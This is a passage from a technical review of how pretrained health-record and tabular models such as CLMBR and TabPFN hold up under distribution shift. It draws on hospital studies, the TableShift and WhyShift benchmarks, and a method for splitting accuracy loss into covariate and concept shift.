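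Researchers usually predict an outcome such as death by fitting a linear probe (here a logistic regression) to the patients' vectors, as OpenAI did with CLIP's image vectors. This step still needs patients whose outcomes are labelled.

### Stanford patients in later years

Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, tested whether CLMBR's predictions stay accurate over time. They trained on Stanford records from 2009–2012 and tested on other patients from those years (ID) and on patients from 2013–2016 and 2017–2021 (OOD). The tasks were to predict death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days. The pretraining sets ranged from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients, with up to 382 million coded events, and excluded the patients used for testing.

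The baseline was a logistic regression on count-based features. These recorded whether each code had appeared in the past day, week or month, or earlier, and whether each test result was above or below the normal range. Boosted trees gave similar results to logistic regression on both kinds of input.

CLMBR had a higher ROC-AUC than the baseline on every task except readmission, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The table shows how far each model's ROC-AUC fell relative to 2009–2012, for the tasks where the drops differed.

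| Task | Test years | CLMBR | Count baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 2013–2021, average | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The study found that CLMBR both performed better than counts and lost less performance over time, but the first result is more consistent. CLMBR performed better in every period on three of the four tasks, while its drop was smaller on two tasks and larger on one. The study's headline figure, an average loss of 3% for CLMBR and 7% for counts after five to nine years, appears to cover only long stays and intensive care. Including readmission would cut the difference by more than half. Guo and colleagues describe the improvement in relative performance as more modest than the improvement in absolute performance. They also found no consistent advantage in calibration, the match between predicted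 and actual risks.

The smaller drops depend on how the model was pretrained. In an earlier version of the study, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2022) pretrained CLMBR on only about 29,000 patients, all of whom had been hospitalized. CLMBR still scored higher than counts on three tasks, but its ROC-AUC fell by a significantly smaller percentage only when predicting long stays. On that task, the same networks trained from scratch generally did better than the pretrained ones in 2017–2021.

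Pretraining on more data also improved the published model's scores on patients from 2020 and 2021. But the larger pretraining sets included later years, up to 2019, so some of the improvement may have come from the data being more recent.

### Moving the Stanford model to Toronto and Boston

*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of CLMBR, with 141 million parameters, pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. The test records came from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and from MIMIC, the public database of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The eight tasks were predicting death, long stay, readmission and five abnormal test results, such as low blood sugar. All models learned these tasks from local labelled patients. The table averages ROC-AUC over the eight tasks.

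| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on local counts | 0.853 | 0.805 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.826 |
| Stanford model, pretrained further on local records | 0.901 | 0.844 |
| Same design, pretrained from scratch on local records | 0.899 | 0.848 |
| Model pretrained at the other of these two hospitals | 0.851 | 0.782 |

The unchanged Stanford model was not significantly better than local boosted trees at either hospital. In Toronto, about two thirds of its lead came from one task, predicting dangerously low sodium, which had only 92 cases in the whole dataset and so about 14 in the test set. After further pretraining on local records, the model was significantly better than boosted trees at both hospitals, though boosted trees were still the best model for predicting long stays at both.

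Pretraining at another hospital doesn't always help. The Toronto model was pretrained on records from well over a million patients, mostly children, and did worse on Boston's adults than boosted trees did. Stanford's records cover both adults and children, which may explain why the Stanford model transferred better.

Further pretraining the Stanford model took less local data than training a model from scratch. With 10% of Toronto's pretraining records or 40% of Boston's, the adapted Stanford model performed statistically indistinguishably from a local model pretrained on all of that hospital's records. Each share is roughly 100,000 patients, more than many hospitals could supply.

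After further pretraining, the model also needed only 128 labelled patients per task, less than 1% of the total, to match boosted trees trained on all the labelled data. Finding these patients would take more work than labelling 128 at random, because half of them had to have the outcome. At Toronto's death rate of 0.6%, a hospital would have to go through about 11,000 admissions to find 64 deaths. The 128 also excludes the validation set, which Guo and colleagues kept at full size for tuning the models.

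These experiments measure how useful the model's patient vectors are at a new hospital when local labels are available. They don't show how well a finished mortality predictor from Stanford would work at another hospital without local labels, as in the test between Dresden and Boston.

### Larger models and stronger baselines

Larger patient-record models have continued to improve on familiar data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.950 for predicting acute coronary syndrome with a 2.4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.936 for a 160-million-parameter version and 0.915 for boosted trees. These are all in-distribution scores, so they don't measure how much performance each model loses under shift.

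Other comparisons are less favourable to pretraining. On MIMIC, *FoMoH* (2025) tested six record models against conventional baselines. With plenty of labelled patients, two of the six scored above the best baseline's 0.76, one matched it and three fell below. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that boosted trees did best of all the methods it compared. The trees used nearly six million features, which summarised every code in MIMIC over many time windows. The count baselines in the Stanford study were much simpler, so its results may overstate the advantage of pretraining.

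In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) found the largest reported difference in how much accuracy pretrained and other models lose when moved to a new hospital. They used 122,251 intensive-care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess to predict 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. A model pretrained at one site averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.810 there and 0.785 at the other two. Boosted trees fell from 0.793 to 0.715, a loss about three times as large.

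However, the two losses don't seem to measure the same thing. The method description suggests that the researchers moved the pretrained network between sites but fitted its outcome classifiers to labelled patients at the new site. They moved the boosted trees as finished predictors, with no labels from the new site. If so, the fairer comparison is with boosted trees trained at the new site, which averaged 0.793. That is slightly better than the transferred network's 0.785, so the study doesn't show that pretraining makes a finished predictor more robust.

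Tests in Europe also gave mixed results. In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) used the Stanford model to predict length of stay at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. It accounted for 70.5% of the variance in (log) length of stay, compared with 68.5% for counts. When they trained on older admissions and tested on admissions from the Covid period, the figures were 65% and 60.8%. The pretrained model's figure fell slightly less, although the two tests also differed in the amount of training data.

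Counts did slightly better than the pretrained model in the rehabilitation and oncology departments. They also did better for patients with several admissions (67.9% against 61.8%), which is odd because the pretrained model is mainly meant to make use of long histories.

*Predicting Hospital Admissions Using Pretrained EHR Embeddings*, a Portuguese study, found instead that the Stanford model's advantage grew with the length of the record. Its ROC-AUC for unplanned admissions was 0.877, compared with 0.770 for counts, but for readmissions the two were almost equal (0.923 and 0.922). Its predicted risks were also less accurate than those of simpler models and needed correcting before use.

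### When the codes change

A model trained on hospital records can fail when hospitals change how they record the same facts. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes. The code for type 2 diabetes without complications, for example, changed from 250.00 to E11.9. A model trained only on the old code would miss the diagnosis in a new patient, even though neither the disease nor its risks had changed. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that prediction performance declined slightly over the years but fell markedly after the switch.

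The later test periods in the 2023 Stanford study include this change. The researchers had converted the records to a common vocabulary called OMOP, which should have reduced the disruption for both models. They didn't separate any remaining effect of coding from changes in patients or treatment.

Converting records to OMOP doesn't eliminate vocabulary mismatches between hospitals. In Pavia, Nicora and colleagues could match 98% of diagnosis codes to the Stanford model's vocabulary, but only 69% of laboratory measurements and 36% of drugs. In Toronto, the Stanford model processed about half as many events as the locally pretrained one, because its vocabulary had no entry for the rest.

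*PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed list of codes with written descriptions. A language model turns a description such as "Measurement: albumin" into a vector, and a separate small network adds the measured value. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the model can accept terms it has never encountered.

To isolate the effect of vocabulary, the researchers rewrote the records of the same Toronto patients using the hospital's own terms. Only two of the thousands of descriptions used in pretraining appeared in the rewritten records. PORTER's average ROC-AUC over 74 tasks fell from 0.884 to 0.848, while a model trained directly on the hospital's terms scored 0.873. A conventional model with a fixed vocabulary could not process the rewritten records.

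They then moved both models to MIMIC. The fixed-vocabulary model had to discard 69% of events, yet it averaged 0.810 over 36 tasks, compared with 0.823 for PORTER and 0.848 for a model pretrained on MIMIC itself. When the researchers replaced PORTER's description vectors with random ones, which carry no meaning, it still scored 0.812. Losing vocabulary hurts performance, but less than the share of discarded events suggests, probably because records are repetitive and the classifiers learn from local labels.

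### How much of the advantage is local?

In the Stanford test over time, CLMBR's pretraining records came from the same hospital as the task data. The model could therefore learn local habits, such as which tests Stanford's doctors order together, from patients whose records the count baseline never used. Excluding the test patients from pretraining prevents the model from memorising their outcomes, but it doesn't remove this local knowledge. A hospital using a model pretrained elsewhere should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

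*Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) compares models with no pretraining, models pretrained on Taiwanese insurance claims, and models pretrained on MIMIC. All of them predict outcomes in MIMIC. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are higher when a model finds more of the patients who have the outcome with fewer false alarms.

| Task | No pretraining | Taiwanese claims | MIMIC |
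|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.5029 | 0.5693 | 0.5933 |
| Long stay | 0.5536 | 0.6378 | 0.6825 |
| Readmission | 0.4127 | 0.4195 | 0.4205 |

Pretraining on foreign records provided 73% of the benefit of local pretraining for predicting death and 65% for predicting long stays. Neither kind helped much with readmission. The unchanged Stanford model provided 59% of local pretraining's improvement over boosted trees in the Toronto experiment and 50% in the Boston one. Much of what these models learn therefore seems to apply at other hospitals, but a substantial part doesn't. Most of these comparisons use MIMIC, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

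Records from other hospitals are most useful to a hospital with few of its own. Burkhart and colleagues found that a model trained at two other sites generally beat a local one when local data were scarce, but local models caught up after about 3,000 patients. Pooling the full data from all three sites raised average ROC-AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816. According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), researchers still don't know how similar two hospitals' patients must be before adapting a model works better than training a new one.

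## Tables without pretraining: TableShift and shifts between US states

We can conclude that pretraining makes tabular models more robust only if a pretrained model beats good models that learn from the same labelled rows without pretraining. Two benchmarks from 2023 show how well models without pretraining do. Most tables in these benchmarks have one row per person, with columns such as age, occupation and insurance.

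### Fifteen tasks and nineteen methods

TableShift, by Gardner and colleagues, is a collection of fifteen tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. The smallest, on voting, has about 8,000 rows, and the largest, on public health insurance, almost 6 million. For each task, the researchers held out one part of the data, such as a region or a type of patient, as the OOD test set and trained on the rest. They compared nineteen methods, including boosted trees, neural networks for tables, and methods meant to improve robustness. They tried 100 settings of each method on each task and kept the one with the highest accuracy on ID validation data.

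The table shows ten of the tasks. The last column gives the drop in accuracy for whichever of two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost or LightGBM, did better on the validation data.

| Outcome | OOD test data | Outcome rate, ID | Outcome rate, OOD | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil answers the next question correctly (ASSISTments) | New schools | 69.5% | 43.7% | 34.5 |
| Borrower falls 90 days behind (HELOC) | People with poor credit ratings | 25.5% | 56.9% | 22.6 |
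| Person has public health insurance | People with disabilities | 22.4% | 63.6% | 14.5 |
| College has a low completion rate | Other types of college | 12.7% | 31.1% | 11.2 |
| Intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 8.5% | 12.4% | 6.3 |
| Patient develops sepsis within six hours | Stays of over 47 hours | 1.2% | 7.5% | 6.1 |
| Child has high blood lead | Poorer families | 2.9% | 8.0% | 5.1 |
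| Person has diabetes | Everyone except white non-Hispanic people | 12.7% | 17.4% | 4.5 |
| Household receives food stamps | One southern region | 19.1% | 22.0% | 2.4 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | New England | 32.1% | 39.8% | 1.3 |

These drops are larger than they would be on randomly chosen tables. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which tuned trees had a statistically significant gap, and where several splits were plausible, they chose the one with the largest gap. The sepsis data came from two hospitals, but splitting by hospital produced no gap, so they split by length of stay. TableShift therefore can't show how often tabular models lose accuracy under shift. Its splits may also bias comparisons against trees, the same problem as with ImageNet-A.

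Even so, no method consistently beat boosted trees. CatBoost, a third kind of boosted trees, averaged 99.4% of the best OOD accuracy any method reached on each task. FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables, came second with 96.8%, and XGBoost and LightGBM averaged 96.4%. Beating XGBoost therefore doesn't show that a pretrained model beats the best method without pretraining.

### Methods meant to improve robustness

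Some of the nineteen methods use groups within the training data, such as regions or types of college, and aim to improve predictions for groups outside it. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the largest error. IRM (invariant risk minimization) learns patterns for which the same predictor is best in every group, and VREx penalises differences in error between groups.

Gardner and colleagues report weak evidence that such methods narrow the shift gap, mainly by lowering ID accuracy rather than raising OOD accuracy. The evidence is probably even weaker than they report. Their averages are meant to cover the same ten tasks for every method, but those for the group-based methods leave out ASSISTments, because its roughly 700 training schools made most of these methods impractical to train. The averages for trees and ordinary networks include that task, where accuracy drops by about 35 points.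 The next table compares the gaps in the published averages with those on the nine tasks that all six methods completed. Accuracies are in percent, and gaps are in points, calculated before rounding.

| Method | Gap, published averages | ID, nine tasks | OOD, nine tasks | Gap, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.8 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 3.5 |
| XGBoost | 7.4 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.1 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
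| Group DRO | 4.1 | 83.2 | 79.1 | 4.1 |
| IRM | 5.1 | 80.0 | 74.9 | 5.1 |
| VREx | 6.6 | 78.6 | 72.0 | 6.6 |

On the same nine tasks, all seven group-based methods had larger gaps between ID and OOD accuracy than the ordinary network, some only slightly larger and others much larger. Their ID accuracy was lower than the network's, and their OOD accuracy was no higher. CatBoost had the highest ID and OOD accuracy and the smallest gap of the six.

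### What the 99% figure means

ID and OOD accuracy correlate at 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Gardner and colleagues also measured label shift as the squared change in the outcome's frequency. They report that ID accuracy and this change together explain 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy, which would leave almost nothing for covariate shift, concept shift or the choice of model to explain.

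The figure depends on how one calculates R², the share of variance explained. Ordinarily, R² compares a regression's errors with those of always guessing the average. The accuracies listed in the paper reproduce the published value of 0.993 if the regression has no intercept and its errors are compared with those of always guessing zero, as is common in software for such regressions. Guessing zero is very easy to beat, since hardly any of the OOD accuracies are below 40%. Calculated this way, ID accuracy alone explains 98.6% of the variance. With an intercept and the ordinary definition, ID accuracy and label shift together explain about 83%.

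That is still a strong relation, but it mostly reflects differences between tasks, which account for 93% of the variance in OOD accuracy in these data. Unemployment is easy to predict correctly because few people are unemployed in either test set, while hospital readmission is hard to predict in both. A line through these tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether the better of two unemployment models will also be better under shift.

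How well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy depends on the task. Across methods, the correlation between the two is 0.92 for college completion but about zero for HELOC, the home-equity loans. On HELOC, XGBoost and most other methods classified 74.5% of the ID borrowers correctly, exactly what a model would score by predicting that nobody falls behind. They scored 43.1% on the OOD borrowers, most of whom did fall behind. CatBoost was slightly worse on the ID borrowers, at 72.7%, but reached 58.2% OOD. The ID difference could easily be chance, since that test set has only 278 borrowers, but the 15-point OOD difference was measured on 6,914 borrowers and is too large to be chance.

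On some tasks, accuracy doesn't measure robustness. All twelve methods trained on the blood-lead task scored 97.1% ID and 92.0% OOD, which are the shares of children without high lead levels in the two test sets. The methods almost certainly predicted "no" for nearly everyone, and the 5.1-point gap is the change in the outcome rate. Nearly all methods did the same for sepsis. On such tasks, a pretrained model could rank patients much better than trees do, and so have a higher ROC-AUC, but still have the same accuracy and gap.

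### Splitting a loss into covariate and concept shift

A change in the outcome rate doesn't show why a model lost accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method to separate the effects of covariate and concept shift. In one example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict employment was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland.

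The two states have different mixes of people, so comparing outcomes for similar people requires a mix of the kinds found in both. DISDE constructs this mix in three steps.

First, it trains a classifier to predict from a row's inputs whether the row comes from the training data or the target data. If the classifier can't distinguish which one a row comes from, similar rows are common in both.

Second, it uses the classifier's probabilities as weights. With equally many rows from each source, a training row's weight is the probability that it came from the target data, and a target row's weight is the probability that it came from the training data. Both weighted samples then have the same mix of inputs, the shared distribution:

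s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the training and target data. The shared density is high only where both of the others are.

Third, it calculates the model's error four times: on the training data (E₁), on the weighted training data (E₂), on the weighted target data (E₃) and on the target data (E₄). The total increase in error is the sum of three differences:

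E₄ − E₁ = (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂) + (E₄ − E₃).

The first and last differences measure covariate shift, because only the mix of people changes in them. In the middle difference, the mix stays fixed and the outcomes change, so it measures concept shift.

In an invented example, 80% of people in the training state are young and 20% are old, and the target state has the reverse. The model's error rate in the training state is 20% for young people and 40% for old people. In the target state, it is 25% for young people and 50% for old people. The shared distribution is half young and half old.

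| Mix of people | Error with training-state outcomes | Error with target-state outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Training state (80% young) | E₁ = 24% | |
| Shared (50% young) | E₂ = 30% | E₃ = 37.5% |
| Target state (20% young) | | E₄ = 45% |

Error rises by 21 points, of which 6 + 7.5 = 13.5 come from covariate shift and 7.5 from concept shift.

The remedy depends on which difference is large. If it is the first, the target state has more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly, and giving them more weight in training may help. If it is the middle one, Cai and colleagues suggest collecting new labels in the target state or adding columns that make the relation between inputs and outcome more stable. If it is the last, the model does badly on kinds of people who were rare or absent in its training data, and the analyst should collect data on them.

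The split depends partly on which mix of people defines it. In the example, the model's error rose by 5 points for young people and 10 for old people, and the shared mix weights the two groups equally. Using the target state's mix instead would give 9 points of concept shift. The method also can't detect concept shift for people who appear only in the target data, because the source data has nobody to compare them with, so it counts any loss on them as covariate shift. It also needs labelled target data, though fewer rows than training a new model would take.

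### Shifts between US states

Liu and colleagues used DISDE in WhyShift, a collection that relies heavily on the American Community Survey (ACS), a large survey by the US Census Bureau. Four of TableShift's tasks also use the ACS. The Bureau asks people in every state and Puerto Rico the same questions, so researchers can train a model in one place and test it in any other. The income task has nine columns and covers about 1.6 million people, and the model predicts whether each person earns at least $50,000. In the other ACS tasks, the model predicts whether someone has public health insurance or has moved in the past year. WhyShift also includes data on taxi trips and road accidents.

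For seven settings, the researchers trained 22 methods with 200 hyperparameter configurations each. The table gives XGBoost's drop in accuracy and the share of that drop that DISDE attributes to concept shift. R² is the share of variance in target accuracy explained by training-state accuracy across all methods and configurations, this time within a single task.

| Task | Shift | Drop (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
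|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trip over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
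| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues picked these pairs to show a range of shifts, and they created the last one by resampling because strong covariate shift was hard to find. Their wider count is better evidence of how common concept shift is. In 87% of the 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop. All these pairs use ACS or traffic data, so the share could be quite different for hospital or bank records.

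ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy best in the two cases where covariate shift dominates. But the fit doesn't get steadily worse as concept shift grows. It is much better for taxi trips, where DISDE attributes the whole drop to concept shift, than for road accidents. The weak fits also include many poorly chosen settings of each method, which nobody would use in practice.

As in TableShift, trees were competitive, with strong target accuracy in six of the seven settings. But their accuracy dropped at least as much as that of other methods, and Liu and colleagues suggest that trees may do well on the target simply because they fit the training data better. If so, trees follow the same pattern as language models on SQuAD.

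### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Gardner and colleagues found that shift gaps in TableShift correlated with label shift (0.70) but had no clear relation to concept shift. They suggested that covariate shift might explain most of the rest. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and the way they measured concept shift makes it weak evidence against WhyShift's result.

The researchers' measure of concept shift compares the internal activations of a neural network, trained on the ID data, when it is given ID and OOD inputs. It doesn't use the outcomes. In the invented hospital where younger patients had become higher risk, the patients' ages were the same as at the training hospital, so the activations would be the same too and the measure would show no concept shift. Across the fifteen tasks, its correlation with the researchers' measure of covariate shift is 0.99, as one would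 expect if both depend mainly on the inputs.

The two findings can also describe the same shift. In the earlier example of a disease that is more common among smokers, the table had no smoking column, and the risk for identical rows was 8% in one region and 14% in another. A model that predicts "no disease" for everyone is 6 points less accurate in the second region. TableShift's analysis would correctly record a change in the outcome rate, and DISDE would correctly attribute the loss to concept shift.

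Some of the disagreement may be real, because the benchmarks split their data differently. TableShift often holds out a group of people, such as those with disabilities, while WhyShift mostly trains models in one place and tests them in another. Liu and colleagues also split several popular datasets by sex and race. On the smallest group, a model trained on the largest group made only slightly more errors than a model trained on the smallest group itself. The relation between inputs and outcome may therefore change less between groups of people in one place than between places.

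### A missing column

The shift from California to Puerto Rico shows how much one column can matter. To find where the relation between people's features and income had changed, Liu and colleagues trained an income model on each place's data, weighting both datasets to a shared distribution of features. They then fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two models' predictions differed. The predictions differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education.

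Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. The income task had no column for language, but the census survey does ask how well people speak English. When Liu and colleagues added the answers, XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the drop from California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in California barely changed, from 81.7% to 81.8%, so a test on Californians alone would not have shown the benefit of the new column.

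The column helped because California has people with every level of English proficiency, so the model could learn how proficiency relates to income there. It made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, where accuracy had fallen by 9.9 points for other reasons.

Without the missing column, the loss can be impossible to avoid. Let u be the missing variable. The relation that a model learns is an average over its values:

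p(y|x) = Σᵤ p(y|x, u) p(u|x).

Even if p(y|x, u) is the same everywhere, p(y|x) changes when p(u|x) does. In the smoking example, suppose two new regions have identical tables of inputs, but a fifth of people smoke in the first, as in the training region, and three fifths smoke in the second. The right predictions are then 8% in the first and 14% in the second. Any model trained on the training region's data gives identical rows the same prediction, so it must be wrong in at least one of the new regions. More training data, a better architecture or unlabelled rows from the new regions wouldn't help.

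A pretrained network has the same limit if it receives only these columns, without labelled rows from the new region or the region's smoking rate.

A column related to the missing variable can reduce the error. Suppose the table includes a blood test that is positive for 90% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. In the training region, a model would learn a risk of 17.3% for people who test positive and 5.4% for the rest. In the region with more smokers, 56% of people test positive, so the model's average prediction rises to 12.0% without retraining. That is much closer to the true 14% than the original 8%.

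### Predicting from causes alone

Some researchers would leave out the blood test because it doesn't cause the disease. They argue that causes keep working the same way in new places, while other correlations may not. In their theory, a predictor based on causes is guaranteed to have the best worst-case performance, but only if the table contains all the direct causes of the outcome and the shift doesn't change how they produce it.

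Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They sorted the columns using medical and social research. They counted a column as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A broader "arguably causal" group added columns with a plausible effect on the outcome, including those where the influence could run both ways. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 columns were causal, such as education and past smoking. The arguably causal group had 17 columns, including those 4 and others such as obesity and exercise. Another 6, such as high blood pressure, were likely effects of diabetes.

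In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every column were more accurate, both ID and OOD, than predictors that used only causal columns. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy was also no smaller for the causal predictors. Adding likely effects of the outcome to the causal columns improved OOD accuracy. Special causal learning methods, including IRM, did no better than ordinary methods that used the selected columns.

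Nastl and Hardt say this doesn't contradict the theory, because its assumptions are unlikely to hold for such tables. In their simulations, causal predictors did better when the shift was strong enough. The strict selection also discards much of the information. For deaths in intensive care, it kept 5 of 7,491 columns, so a predictor using only those columns would do badly even without a shift.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. When the distribution of such a variable changes, covariate, label and concept shift can occur together. Columns that aren't causes can still carry information about the hidden variable, as the blood test does about smoking, and a predictor that uses only causes loses that information.

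They illustrate the problem with simulated data in which the outcome rises with the input within each place, but places with higher inputs have lower outcomes because of a hidden variable. A linear model trained on the pooled data wrongly predicted that the outcome falls as the input rises, as did models trained with IRM, VREx and Group DRO. Adding summaries of each place's inputs, such as their mean and spread, corrected the direction, and adding a column related to the hidden variable improved predictions further.

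The averages in *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, suggest that accuracy falls mainly because useful columns are left out. XGBoost's average OOD accuracy was 69.9% with the strictly causal columns, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. An ordinary neural network did slightly better OOD with the arguably causal columns (73.8%) than with the full set (73.3%). Adding the remaining columns to the arguably causal ones therefore made little difference on average.

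When there is no related column, the practical remedy is labelled data from the new place, and a small amount can help. Liu and colleagues added labelled data on 250 Puerto Ricans to their data on 20,000 Californians. Choosing those 250 from the groups where the two income models had disagreed improved accuracy more than choosing them at random. Using labelled Puerto Rican data only to choose each method's settings also substantially improved the tree-based models.

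## TabPFN and similar models on the TableShift tasks

Pretrained models for tables were scarce until about 2023, partly because many of the most useful tables are private. Public tables also share no vocabulary. A language model is trained on the same words across many texts, but a column called "status" can hold marital status in one table and the progress of an order in another, and a 3 can be a count, a code or a temperature, so what a network learns about one such column may be useless for the next.

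Synthetic data avoids both problems. A program can generate as many artificial tables as the developers have the computing power to use, and a network trained on enough of them can learn a general method for predicting one column from the others, whatever the columns mean. Müller and colleagues developed this approach, the prior-data fitted network (PFN), in 2022, and TabPFN applied it to tables a year later.

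The first TabPFN could handle only small, clean tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, lists the dataset sizes each version supports. Where the table gives a range of parameter counts, the version has separate networks for predicting classes and quantities.

| Version | Released | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
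| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN's main rivals include TabICL and its successor TabICLv2, Mitra, LimiX, Google's TabFM and, since November 2026, Seldon. Most are also trained on synthetic tables, but those tables are generated differently. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), Mitra mixes causal models with ensembles of decision trees to better control the boundaries between classes. It is hard to say how much such choices matter. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that TabPFN v2 changed its synthetic data and its network at the same time, so nobody can attribute its gains to the data alone. Unlike most of these models, TabDPT was trained on real public tables.

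Prior Labs writes that pretrained models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks, where training and test rows come from the same source. On TabArena, a 51-dataset benchmark, the top ten entries are all either pretrained models or systems that tune and combine many models. The best pretrained models therefore start with an in-distribution advantage over trees, which may change under shift.

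### How a PFN learns

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain the training of TabPFN v2 for statisticians. It begins with a random structural causal model, which is a set of variables joined by arrows and a rule for computing each variable from those that point to it:

zₖ = fₖ(variables with arrows into zₖ, εₖ),

where εₖ is random noise. The rule fₖ can be a neural network or a decision tree, so the variables can depend on one another smoothly or in jumps.

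The program draws new noise for every row and computes the variables, which gives a table. One variable serves as the outcome and others as the input columns. The program then splits the rows into labelled rows and queries. The network receives the labelled rows complete with their outcomes, but only the inputs of the queries, and gives a probability for each possible outcome. Its loss on a query is

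−log q(y | x, D),

where D is the set of labelled rows, x is the query's inputs, y is its true outcome and q is the probability that the network gave to that outcome. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss and moves on to a table from another random causal model. TabPFN v2 learned from about 130 million tables.

On average, the loss is lowest when the network's output matches the posterior predictive distribution:

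p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Here θ is one possible process for generating the data. The formula weights each process's prediction by how plausible the process is given the labelled rows. The "prior" in the name of these networks is the distribution from which the program draws its causal models, and it determines how plausible each process is before the network sees any rows.

An invented example with only two processes shows the calculation. In process A, 10% of patients of a certain kind die, and in process B, 30% do. Both processes are equally plausible at first. Three of ten labelled patients of this kind died, which is 4.6 times as likely under B as under A. This raises the probability of B to 82%, so the predicted risk of death for the next such patient is 0.18 × 10% + 0.82 × 30%, or about 26%. With realistic numbers of processes, nobody can work out the integral exactly,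 but a trained PFN approximates it in one pass without changing its weights.

### Training without shift

In ordinary PFN training, a table's labelled rows and queries always come from the same causal model. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When to Trust a PFN* that PFNs are designed for labelled rows and queries that follow the same distribution.

Suppose the next patient in the example is at another hospital, where process A holds. The right prediction is 10%, but the network still predicts 26%, because the queries in its training always followed the same process as the labelled rows. More labelled patients from the first hospital would increase the error by moving the prediction towards 30%.

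Covariate shift is a milder problem in theory. The formula gives a prediction for any x, and if p(y|x) is the same everywhere, the labelled rows are still evidence about the right process. But the network only approximates the formula, and it was trained on few queries that look unlike all the labelled rows.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined how three of these networks make predictions. TabPFN v2 behaves much like a weighted vote among the labelled rows, with most of the weight going to a few rows that the network treats as similar to the query. When the researchers gave every row equal weight at the layer where this happens, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always predicting the most common class. TabICLv2 instead behaves as if it averaged the labelled rows of each class and picked the class whose average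 is nearest to the query. Both models therefore apply the relation between inputs and outcome in the labelled rows to the queries, even if it doesn't hold for them.

A second mismatch is between real tables and the synthetic ones a PFN is trained on. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) notes that how well a PFN works on a real table depends on how closely the table resembles those drawn from its prior. This mismatch affects both ID and OOD scores, so it doesn't necessarily widen the shift gap.

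Developers can build distribution shift into the synthetic training data. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added grouped tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows. An earlier variant, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, was trained on synthetic data whose causal model changes over time. Most of the models tested below lack such training.

### Nine pretrained models on three tasks

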